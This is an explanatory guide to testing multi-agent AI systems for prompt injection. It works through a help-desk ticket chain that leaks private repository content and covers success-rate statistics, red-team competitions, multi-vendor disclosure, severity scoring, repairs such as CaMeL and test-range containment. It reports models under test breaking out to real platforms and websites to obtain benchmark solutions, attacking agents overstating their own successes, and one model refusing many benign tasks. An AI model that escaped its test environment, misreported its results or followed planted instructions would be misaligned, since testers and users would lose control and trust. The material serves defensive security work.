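The main objection to a controlled reproduction is that it proves a flaw in the replica, not in the system people use. The real stack may have a filter that the testers didn't know about, or someone may have changed an agent's instructions the week before. A replica can also hide a flaw, for example if the real messenger agent has an old, unlisted permission that the replica lacks.

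OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025 shows both problems. While the institute tested safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI switched off its account-banning system and shared information that outsiders don't have. This made the testing more efficient. By OpenAI's account, it also exposed some failures that a real attacker would have found much harder to discover. The tests could not show how easily someone could exploit those failures against the full set of protections. End-to-end tests of the product also found configuration errors that let malicious content through without triggering moderation. A replica with a corrected configuration would not have contained those errors.

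CAISI dealt with the difference between test and production systems by studying ChatGPT Agent before its release and then testing the released product, with OpenAI's cooperation. Most testers will have less freedom to test in production, but they can still confirm that their replica matches the production system in the parts relevant to the flaw.

The owners first export the real stack's current model version, instructions, tool list and permissions, and the testers compare these with the replica's. This involves no attack and is often enough to show whether the replica matches the real stack.

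If doubts remain, the owners can agree to one limited check under the rules of engagement. The testers file a ticket in the real system from a dummy account. The ticket describes an invented bug and contains a new marker, but doesn't ask for anything private. An employee stops the resulting post before it reaches the public channel. The logs show whether the ticket's text passed through the triage agent and the task file to the coding agent, and whether the summary reached the messenger agent. The owners can confirm from the permission settings that the coding agent has access to the private repository.

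This check confirms the edges without moving any private information. The marker can be in the ticket this time, because the testers are tracing the customer's text, not trying to extract a secret. The check doesn't prove that the real coding agent would obey a planted request. The replica provides good evidence for that if its model, instructions and tools are the same as the real agent's.

An owner who wants stronger proof could authorise one complete run in production, with the marker in a dummy file and the post still held back. This is rarely worth the risk if the repair is as simple as adding a rule against posting private repository content.

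If the comparison reveals a real difference, such as a filter on outgoing summaries, the testers should add it to the replica and repeat both the attack and the controls. If the attack then stops working, the filter is the only thing protecting the repository, and the owners should know this before anyone removes it.

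## Measuring an exploit that works only some of the time

The same ticket can put the marker in the public channel on one run and fail on the next, even if the testers restored the replica in between. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the software running it usually picks among them at random. If the coding agent starts its plan differently, it may open a different file, whose contents then influence its later steps. Search results and the order of jobs in a queue can also vary between runs.

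A single success proves that an exploit can work but reveals little about how often, since an exploit that works 90% of the time and one that works 5% of the time can both succeed on the first try. Mixed outcomes are common. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two models attempted each of 79 hacking puzzles ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the puzzles (49%), and the other did so for 45 (57%).

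### Chains and repeated attempts

The attack success rate, *p*, is the share of attempts in which a defined harmful outcome occurs. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For the ticket stack, suppose the triage agent keeps a planted request in the job 80% of the time, the coding agent follows it 50% of the time, and the messenger agent posts the resulting summary 25% of the time. If these steps are independent, one ticket succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1, or 10%. Someone who files 20 tickets has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of at least one success.

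Real links may not be independent. If two agents use the same model, wording that works on one will often work on the other. In the extreme case, every request that could get past the messenger agent would also get past the other two, and the chain would succeed 25% of the time. The chain could also never succeed, for instance if only blunt requests survive the triage agent's summary and the messenger agent always removes them. The three link rates alone are compatible with anything from 0% to 25%, so testers should measure the whole chain. If they have to measure links separately, they should test each one only with material that got through the links before it.

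Attempts can also affect each other. A note left in the memory store may make the next ticket more likely to succeed, while a suspicious employee may block the account after the fifth. Averaging across different attacks can also mislead. If one attack always works and another never does, their average success rate is 50%. Using that average, the formula would predict a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, even for the attack that never works.

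An early experiment by the US institute CAISI shows how large this effect can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, tested an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. CAISI planted instructions for five harmful tasks in AgentDojo's simulated settings, which include an office workspace and a bank. The mildest task was to send an innocuous email to an untrusted address, and the most serious was to steal and delete the user's largest files, then demand a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% when CAISI tried each one 25 times.

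If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. The lower figure makes sense if some attacks worked nearly every time and others hardly ever did. CAISI did find large differences between the tasks.

Newer models show the same pattern on tests from Gray Swan, a security company. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

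| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% within 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

Applying the formula to an average success rate overstates the combined rate whenever the underlying rates differ, as they nearly always do. But a particular stack's one exposed path may be among those that work nearly every time. Testers should report each path separately and, where an attacker could try repeatedly, measure repeated attempts directly. Not all developers publish such measurements. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for up to 200 attempts in some settings, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google gave no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

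### When every attempt fails

Suppose the testers run the ticket attack 60 times and the marker never appears. The attack's true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. A higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of 60-run tests, so the testers can report an upper bound of 4.9% at 95% confidence.

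If the true rate were at that bound of 4.9%, someone who filed 20 tickets would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A single failed run rules out only rates above 95%, and the testers would need 299 independent runs without a success to get the bound below 1%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent run, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%. This bound applies to the average over scenarios like those tested, and the rate in any one scenario could be much higher.

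Both bounds also assume that the attacker uses the attacks in the test. In the 2025 experiment, the strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the workspace tasks, and the best one worked 81% of the time on the tasks they had held back. The new attacks were also effective in AgentDojo's other three settings, which the specialists had not used to develop them. Repeating the old attack more times would have made the 11% estimate more precise without revealing that stronger attacks were possible.

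### What the public competitions counted

Public competitions pay people to find attacks that work, which brings in attackers who adapt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Participants attacked through the chat window and through material the agent read. By Gray Swan's count, the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed 1,613 times in 110,089 chats (1.47%).

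The totals imply an overall success rate of about 3.4%, but the paper also gives an average of 12.7%, so the two figures must use different denominators or ways of averaging. The organisers then selected 4,700 high-quality attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 queries. The earlier rates measure how often participants' attempts worked. The later test shows how many settings an attacker with a good collection of attacks could eventually get past, so it is more useful to a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker will get in.

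*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with newer models. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that differences in robustness did not consistently follow differences in capability. That conclusion has probably aged better than the success rates, since both models have been overtaken.

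Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. Dividing successes by submissions would give an overall success rate of 12.8%, four times the 3.2% rate across all attempts.

The participants also knew more than most real attackers would, because they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since the rates average over participants of very different skill, and an expert who concentrated on one target could do better. The confidence interval for agents using tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, is narrow because there were so many attempts, but it doesn't account for differences between attackers, and another group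 could produce a rate well outside it.

When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, many failed against the same model they had worked on before. Rerun success rates were at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, so up to half of the reruns against each could still have failed.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that aren't comparable. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, succeeded 0.5% of the time over all attempts in the competition, 2.5% when the researchers reran 2,679 selected attacks, and 4.7% on a single attempt in the separate Gray Swan test. A rival could look better or worse than Opus 4.5 depending on which figure a buyer used.

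### What the joint exercise found about method

An international network of AI safety institutes and government offices ran the exercise with the 79 hacking puzzles. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission took part. The network published the results in January 2026 and was more interested in how to test agents than in the models' scores.

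One part of the exercise measured two models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, using the 79 puzzles and a harder set of 40. The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so running ten attempts added little. This helps when planning a benchmark with dozens of tasks, but it doesn't apply to a single exploit. If ten attempts on one path all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

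The institutes also varied the settings. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced one model's success rate and barely changed the other's. (The report's summary swaps the two models.) Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest trying a range of settings on a few representative tasks before the full test.

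Some failures came from the test itself. One puzzle gave the wrong filename, which caused four of an agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents could often have worked around these faults, so the search doesn't prove that the faults caused the failures.

The other part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Each model ran through the 156 tasks only once in each language, so a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks. Two other models judged the outcomes, and they disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. Testers can avoid most of this disagreement when a script can check for success, for example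 by looking for a marker. The report recommends stating the number of samples and the confidence intervals with every result.

### The same model in a different harness

TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes a study by Lasso Security of how much the harness affects an attack. Lasso is a vendor with a commercial interest in showing that tests of the model alone are inadequate. It built an attacking agent and ran it with the same instructions, tools and targets in two harnesses, LangChain's open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Five models each attempted 20 missions, such as extracting confidential data, against simulated applications. Each model ran every mission five times in each harness, for a total of 1,000 runs.

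The deepagents and Claude SDK harnesses had almost the same average success rate, but the results for individual models could differ greatly. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude SDK. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) gives the rates as roughly 24% and 1%, although 22 successes would be 22% if each harness had 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both.

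Kimi's result came from a compatibility fault. The Claude SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so Lasso had to translate messages to and from the other companies' models, and the translation cut Kimi's attacks short. They lasted an average of 14.3 turns in deepagents and 1.0 in the SDK. A tester who used only the SDK could have mistaken this fault for a weak attacker. The request format also affected the defences, as a content filter blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents and none of its attempts at the same missions from the SDK.

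The attacking agents also often misjudged whether they had succeeded. They claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. If the agents had graded themselves, the measured success rate would have been about 42%, when the true rate was 25%.

Lasso changed the attacker's harness, so its study doesn't directly show how much a company's own harness affects the company's exposure. The comparison of OpenClaw with its relatives is better evidence for that, because all of them ran on the same open-weight model and some resisted many more attacks than others. *How good is your harness?*, a paper on how well agents perform command-line tasks, found that choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model. That paper didn't measure security, but it makes Lasso's general point more credible than a vendor's study could on its own.

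### What a result must state

A success rate is hard to interpret without the conditions that produced it. The table lists the minimum to report, using a made-up result for the ticket stack.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and harness versions | The dated model release, harness version and settings for each of the three agents |
| Attempts | 60 runs of one ticket, each on a clean replica, with none left out |
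| Attacker's knowledge | An ordinary customer's account, with no access to the agents' instructions or the repository |
| Success condition | The complete marker appears in the public channel within an hour |
| Result and interval | 6 successes in 60 runs, or 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 20% |

The interval matters because an outsider who submits 20 tickets has a 56% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 4%, and a 99% chance if it is 20%, assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI's figure of 50% for the attack on ChatGPT Agent would have an interval of about 19% to 81% if it came from five successes in ten attempts, but only 47% to 53% if it came from 500 in 1,000.

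Testers should also disclose how they chose the ticket. If they tried 30 versions and kept the one that worked most often, some of its apparent success was probably luck. They can correct for this by rerunning the chosen ticket and calculating its success rate from the new runs only.

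## Reporting and fixing a flaw that lies between products

Suppose the three agents in the ticket example come from three suppliers, and the testers have shown that a stranger's ticket can bring a private setting into the public channel. Each supplier could correctly reply that its own agent behaved as designed, even though the company is still leaking passwords.

The company that connected the agents can usually stop the leak first, because it controls the connections. But other customers may have connected the same products in the same way, so the suppliers need to know as well.

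### A dispute over MCP

A real disagreement of this kind began in January 2026. An MCP server can run on the same machine as the agent, and the official developer kits start it by running a command from the product's configuration. The firm OX Security found products that let users edit this configuration, in one case without logging in, and so choose the command. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a command that didn't start an MCP server still ran before producing an error. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, planted text could lead the agent to change its own MCP settings, and the new command then ran without any further action by the user.

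flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post, quotes the replies. Anthropic, which created MCP, said the behaviour was an explicit part of how such servers work and called the design "a secure default". LangChain, which makes software for building agents, said the application's author was responsible for checking untrusted input. FastMCP, another library, said it was following the MCP specification. Anthropic declined to change the protocol, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports.

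This position is reasonable because the interface exists to start local programs, and the developer kit can't distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's. The application is better placed to check where a command came from. A product that lets strangers choose a command would be unsafe with almost any library that starts programs.

OX Security objects in *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* that these answers moved the risk to users. By then, OX had made over 30 disclosures, which led to ten entries in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. When so many teams make the same mistake, the interface probably makes that mistake easy to make. OX suggested that developers either approve a list of commands in advance or switch on an option whose name warns that arbitrary commands are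 unsafe.

Although the vendors have the better argument about where the mistake occurs, OX has the better one about how to prevent it. A warning in the option's name wouldn't stop a careless developer, but it would be easy to add and would show up in a code review. OX sells supply-chain security, so it benefits from presenting these cases as one enormous flaw. Its list of affected products is better evidence than its estimate of more than 200,000 exposed servers, of which it confirmed 7,374. OX also ran commands on six companies' live services. Anyone doing the same should first get each company's consent.

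### Coordinating several vendors

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and both publish the details once users can protect themselves. The agreed period of silence is an embargo. The usual reference for cases with more than one vendor is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. It distinguishes upstream vendors, which supply a component, from downstream vendors, which build it into their own products. Peer vendors are at the same level of the supply chain, such as makers of competing products that use the same component.

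Timing is harder with several vendors because if one publishes its fix early, attackers may recognise the same flaw in the others' products. FIRST recommends a "reasonable" embargo but doesn't specify a number of days. *Multiparty CVD*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that a coordinator will almost certainly miss a downstream vendor or make vendors whose fixes are ready wait for the rest.

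The finder may not know who else has the flaw. FIRST's example is httpoxy, a flaw in the way web servers passed information to programs. People discovered it in 2001 and rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated it widely until 2016, when an exploit was already in use. The investigation produced 14 CVE entries.

Communication also becomes more complicated as more parties are involved. Among five parties, there are ten pairs that may need to communicate, and among ten there are 45. A coordinator can pass messages between them, and FIRST advises choosing one lead if several coordinators are involved. The coordinator can also give a second technical opinion when a vendor denies that there is a flaw. FIRST also advises vendors that don't fix a reported flaw to publish their reasons.

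Some vendors are slow to respond. OX reported its finding to LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, on 11 January 2026 and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March. In such cases, FIRST allows a limited public notice that names the product and the worst possible harm, so that users can at least prepare, but gives no hint of how to exploit the flaw.

FIRST's categories fit the MCP dispute well but the ticket example less well. The suppliers of the three agents may never have heard of each other, and the company that connected them may be the only party that has contracts with all three. That company should therefore lead until a coordinator takes over. It will probably have more success asking each supplier for a specific change than asking who was at fault. For example, the triage agent's supplier can add a field that records each job's origin without conceding that its product was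 vulnerable.

### What a useful report contains

Every supplier should receive the whole path, because its own part will look harmless in isolation.

| Part of the report | In the ticket example |
|---|---|
| Map of the path | The five edges from the public ticket to the public channel, with the owner of each component |
| Failed assumption | The coding agent treats every job as internal, although some contain a stranger's text |
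| Reproduction package | The replica's configuration, the ticket, the script that checks for the marker, and the control runs |
| Measured rate | 6 successes in 60 runs, with the interval and conditions |
| Harm shown | A marker from the replica's private repository appeared in its public channel |
| Harm inferred | Strangers could obtain working passwords, because the owners say the real repository contains some |

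Vendors are most likely to dispute the inferred harm, so keeping it separate protects the rest of the report. The testers should send the reproduction package only to people who need it, and only through a secure channel.

Reports on AI products often lack basic facts. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, since someone might use the same model through a website or inside another company's editor. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the details to free text. Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, but only two forms asked this. A report on an agent stack should give the version and access route for each agent.

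*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, grew out of a 2024 workshop. Participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Their system, FLARE-AI, turns one form into a standard report that the person who found the flaw can send to several recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations when it opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026.

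One of its routes leads to VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, where staff can contact the affected vendors and issue CVE numbers. The US government's Gold Eagle programme for reporting vulnerabilities also uses VINCE, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FLARE-AI's developers treat flaws that spread through the AI supply chain as future work. For now, someone who finds a flaw between products would probably do better to contact a coordinator directly and include the map.

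### Scoring a chain

Vendors use severity scores to decide what to fix first. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much that would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems.

If each of the three suppliers scores only its own agent, all three severity scores may be low. The messenger agent has no access to secrets, the coding agent reads only what it has permission to read, and the triage agent only copies a customer's words, but together they publish passwords. CAISI's team found something similar in ChatGPT Agent, where two software flaws that had looked useless became serious when combined with a hijacking attack.

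Testers should therefore score the complete path, from what an outsider needs at the start to the harm at the end. They can also score each component separately for customers who use only one of the products. They should report the measured success rate beside the score, because CVSS describes difficulty only in broad categories.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reports that OWASP presented a draft in November 2025 and expected version 1.0 in 2026. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026) dates to 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and adjusts it for factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, according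 to the summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. This should help with a single powerful agent but may help less with the ticket path, where no single agent has especially broad powers, so the testers still need to describe the chain in words.

### Repairs and what they cost

Four kinds of repair could close the ticket path, and they can be combined.

| Repair | In the ticket stack | What it leaves open | Main cost |
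|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower credentials | The coding agent's token no longer opens the settings files | Leaks of code the agent still needs | The agent can't fix bugs in those files |
| Labels that preserve origin | Each job records that its text came from a public ticket | Everything, unless software acts on the label | Every supplier has to keep the label intact |
| Separating untrusted reading from powerful action | A model without tools reads the ticket, and a plan made beforehand determines the actions | False or misleading content within the planned steps | Tasks that need a new plan halfway through may fail |
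| Checks outside the model | Software blocks posts that contain private repository content | Reworded secrets, if the check only compares text | Some legitimate posts have to wait for a person |

Narrowing credentials is usually the best first fix, because it limits the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet. To narrow them, the owners need to know which agent holds each credential. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports that organisations without this knowledge lose control of how far damage can spread.

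#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from 2025, combines separation with origin labels and checks outside the model. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets the possible actions in advance. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can block a tool call that would break a security policy, such as one that sends private data to someone without permission to read it.

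*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protection holds when agents delegate to each other. The researchers built a system in which an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each used CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also sent the email.

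The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. Labels showing where the data came from stay attached when the data passes between agents.

The researchers ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Older models gained most of the benefit. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5% with CaMeL on each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might do better. The two versions of CaMeL differed by only about nine successful attacks, but all of them crossed from one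 agent to another in the way the researchers had described.

CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, protecting each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Developers had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any results.

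The help desk is a harder case than these benchmarks because the request comes from a stranger's ticket instead of a trusted user. A plan made without reading the ticket could still tell the coding agent to find the bug, fix it and summarise the work, but the stranger's words could influence what goes into the summary. Stopping the leak would then depend on a policy against posting private content, and the researchers tested CaMeL without any such policies. The company could add that rule to its existing stack with much less work than rebuilding the stack around CaMeL.

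### Retesting the repair

The retest starts with the original case, on the same replica and with the same success condition. It needs enough runs to make it unlikely that the attack failed by chance. If the attack worked 10% of the time before the repair, ten runs would all finish without a leak about 35% of the time even if the repair did nothing. For 60 runs, that falls to about 0.2%. The testers should also run the attack with the repair switched off. If it still doesn't work, something else has changed, such as the model.

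They then vary the attack by rewording the request, moving it into an attachment or splitting it between two tickets. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already had a filter that allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX Security got past it in one step by having a permitted program run a forbidden command. A retest that only repeated the blocked command would have missed this bypass.

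Testers should next try other paths to the same sink. Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered users only two ways to connect an MCP server, neither of which started a local program. But Letta's own server still accepted a third way that did, and OX used it to run commands. On the ticket stack, a filter on the ticket form would not stop a request that reaches the task file by email or through a note in the memory store, so the testers should go back to the map and try every route that ends in the public channel.

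Finally, the testers check that the stack can still do normal work. They give it the same ordinary tickets before and after the repair, including some that legitimately mention settings, and compare how many it resolves. Without this check, a system that refuses everything would look secure. In the CaMeL study, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no attack, possibly because the test environment resembled a known security benchmark.

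When several suppliers are making repairs, their updates will probably arrive on different days. The company should keep its own temporary block in place until the testers have run the whole chain with all the updates installed. The testers should then run it again with the block removed.

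## Building and sharing a test range

A retest needs the same replica in the same state as before, and so does a test after an agent gains a tool. A company that rebuilds the replica by hand each time will lose days and probably get some detail wrong. It can instead keep the replica as a range, which is an isolated environment with simulated targets that testers can start, attack and restore whenever they need it. Sharing the range with other testers spreads the cost but exposes all of them to its operator's mistakes.

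### How a run passes through a range

Suppose the software company turns the ticket stack into a range. At the start of each run, software sets up the replica that the testers previously built by hand. The replica contains fresh copies of every component, which serve as the simulated targets, along with a new marker and credentials that work nowhere else.

The network connects the copies to each other and to the tester's entry point, which here is the ticket form. Ideally it connects them to nothing else, but unless the company runs its own models, the range needs at least one outside connection so the agents can reach the model provider's service.

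A person can attack the ticket form from a browser, but an AI agent needs a harness to do so. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent system into an orchestrator, a worker and a front end for the user. The orchestrator runs the cycle of model calls, keeps the agent's memory and enforces any limits on its actions. The worker, a machine stocked with security tools, carries out the agent's commands and is usually the only part in direct contact with the target.

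When the run ends, a scoring program checks the state of the targets, for example by searching the public channel for the marker. The scorer and the logs should be on machines that the attacker can't reach. Otherwise an agent that can run code might read the answer or alter the logs.

The range then deletes the copies. Resetting an agent is harder than resetting an ordinary computer, because deleting the machine does not clear memory that a supplier hosts elsewhere. Testers can check the reset by searching a fresh copy for the previous run's marker.

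### Three kinds of range

| Kind of range | Who attacks | What they attack | What a high success rate means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica of an agent stack | People, often with AI tools | A copy of one company's agents | The company's stack is exposed |
| Simulated network | An AI agent | Computers and services with planted flaws | The agent is a capable attacker |
| Public competition arena | Anyone who signs up | Agents that the organisers host | Those agents resist that crowd poorly |

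A replica range has to resemble one particular stack, so its results are most useful to that stack's owners. The operator usually knows who the testers are and can hold them to the rules of engagement.

Containment matters most on a simulated network, because the attacker is a model whose next action nobody can predict, and the testers may have removed some of its safeguards to see what it can do. Scoring is also more complicated than on the ticket range, because a network attack takes many steps and a model may complete only some of them.

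The UK AI Security Institute, for example, uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Counting completed steps distinguishes a model that gets most of the way from one that fails at the start, which a pass or fail result would not. But the average number of steps can hide how often a model finishes. If one model stops after step 16 in all ten of its runs, and another completes all 32 steps in five runs and none in the other five, both average 16 steps, but only the second ever completes the attack. Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model may gain four steps by solving one hard problem and three easy ones that follow from it. A useful report therefore gives the average, the number of complete runs and the step at which incomplete runs most often stopped.

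Companies can now buy this kind of testing for their own security agents. Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* describes a commercial range that scores an agent on a defined job, records whether it passes or fails each environment, and tracks its performance over time. Hack The Box, which sells the range, regularly adds environments that reflect new vulnerabilities and attack patterns. A good score suggests that the agent can do the job, but not that it is safe to deploy.

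Public competitions, such as those Gray Swan ran, bring in far more attackers than a company could hire. The organisers can't vet everyone who signs up, so they should assume that some participants will attack the scoring system or each other. A participant's permission comes from the competition's rules and covers only the systems the organisers host.

### What sharing adds and what it risks

Sharing a test range mainly makes results easier to compare. If two companies test their models on different networks, a difference in scores may come from the networks. Using the same range rules that out, although the testers still have to match the harness, the number of attempts and the success condition.

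Governments have also been working on common methods. The international network that ran the joint exercise with the 79 hacking puzzles has since completed its first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute announced it in July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Sharing a range also saves money and time. Irregular, an Israeli company, tests models for AI developers before release. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a job typically involves at least thousands of simulations, on the new model and at least one other for comparison, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. Few companies would build a range with that capacity for occasional use.

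The more people use a range, however, the more likely its solutions are to leak. If a user publishes a walkthrough that ends up in a model's training data, the model's score will partly measure its memory. An agent may also look for the solution itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in July that models under test at OpenAI had reached another company's platform while trying to obtain the solution to a benchmark. Operators can limit the problem by generating new secrets for each run, storing solutions well away from the range and retiring old scenarios.

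Users can also interfere with each other. If two testers share one copy of the ticket stack, the first may leave a note in the memory store that makes the second's attack succeed. One agent may also exhaust a service that another agent needs, or leave messages for that agent. Giving every run its own copy prevents most of this, but each copy adds cost, and the copies may still share a network, a logging service or a scorer.

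The most serious risk of a shared range is that one configuration error affects every customer. In 2026, a single scenario at Irregular led models from several developers to act against a real website. In November, Bloomberg reported that four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) had disclosed hacking incidents in tests Irregular oversaw. Developers with separate ranges would also have made mistakes, but probably not all the same one. However, one repair to a shared range protects every customer.

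### Safeguards

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance covers tests of models' hacking ability and of agents that an organisation wants to use for cyber defence. It focuses on tests where the agent can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, and on tests where the testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and access, limiting permissions, testing the emergency shutdown and learning from incidents. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards.

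The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. It then resumed most of its evaluation work, though it described these changes as a first phase.

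#### Blocking the way out

The range should block egress by default, so that traffic leaves only where the operator has made an exception. Instructions to the model can't block traffic. In one of the 2026 tests, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the environment had a working connection.

The operator should test the block from inside the range, because a firewall may not block everything its settings were meant to block. Before each run, a small program on the worker can try to contact a machine that the operator owns outside the range. If the message arrives, the range should cancel the run. The check takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone remembering to do it when a deadline is close.

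A simple check won't find subtler routes. OpenAI left a few outbound connections from its training systems open for metrics, logging and authentication, and set AI agents to look for flaws in them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in almost every one of these services, the agents found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched the services and tightened the network restrictions. A range needs many of the same services, so its operator should treat each permitted connection as a seam and test it.

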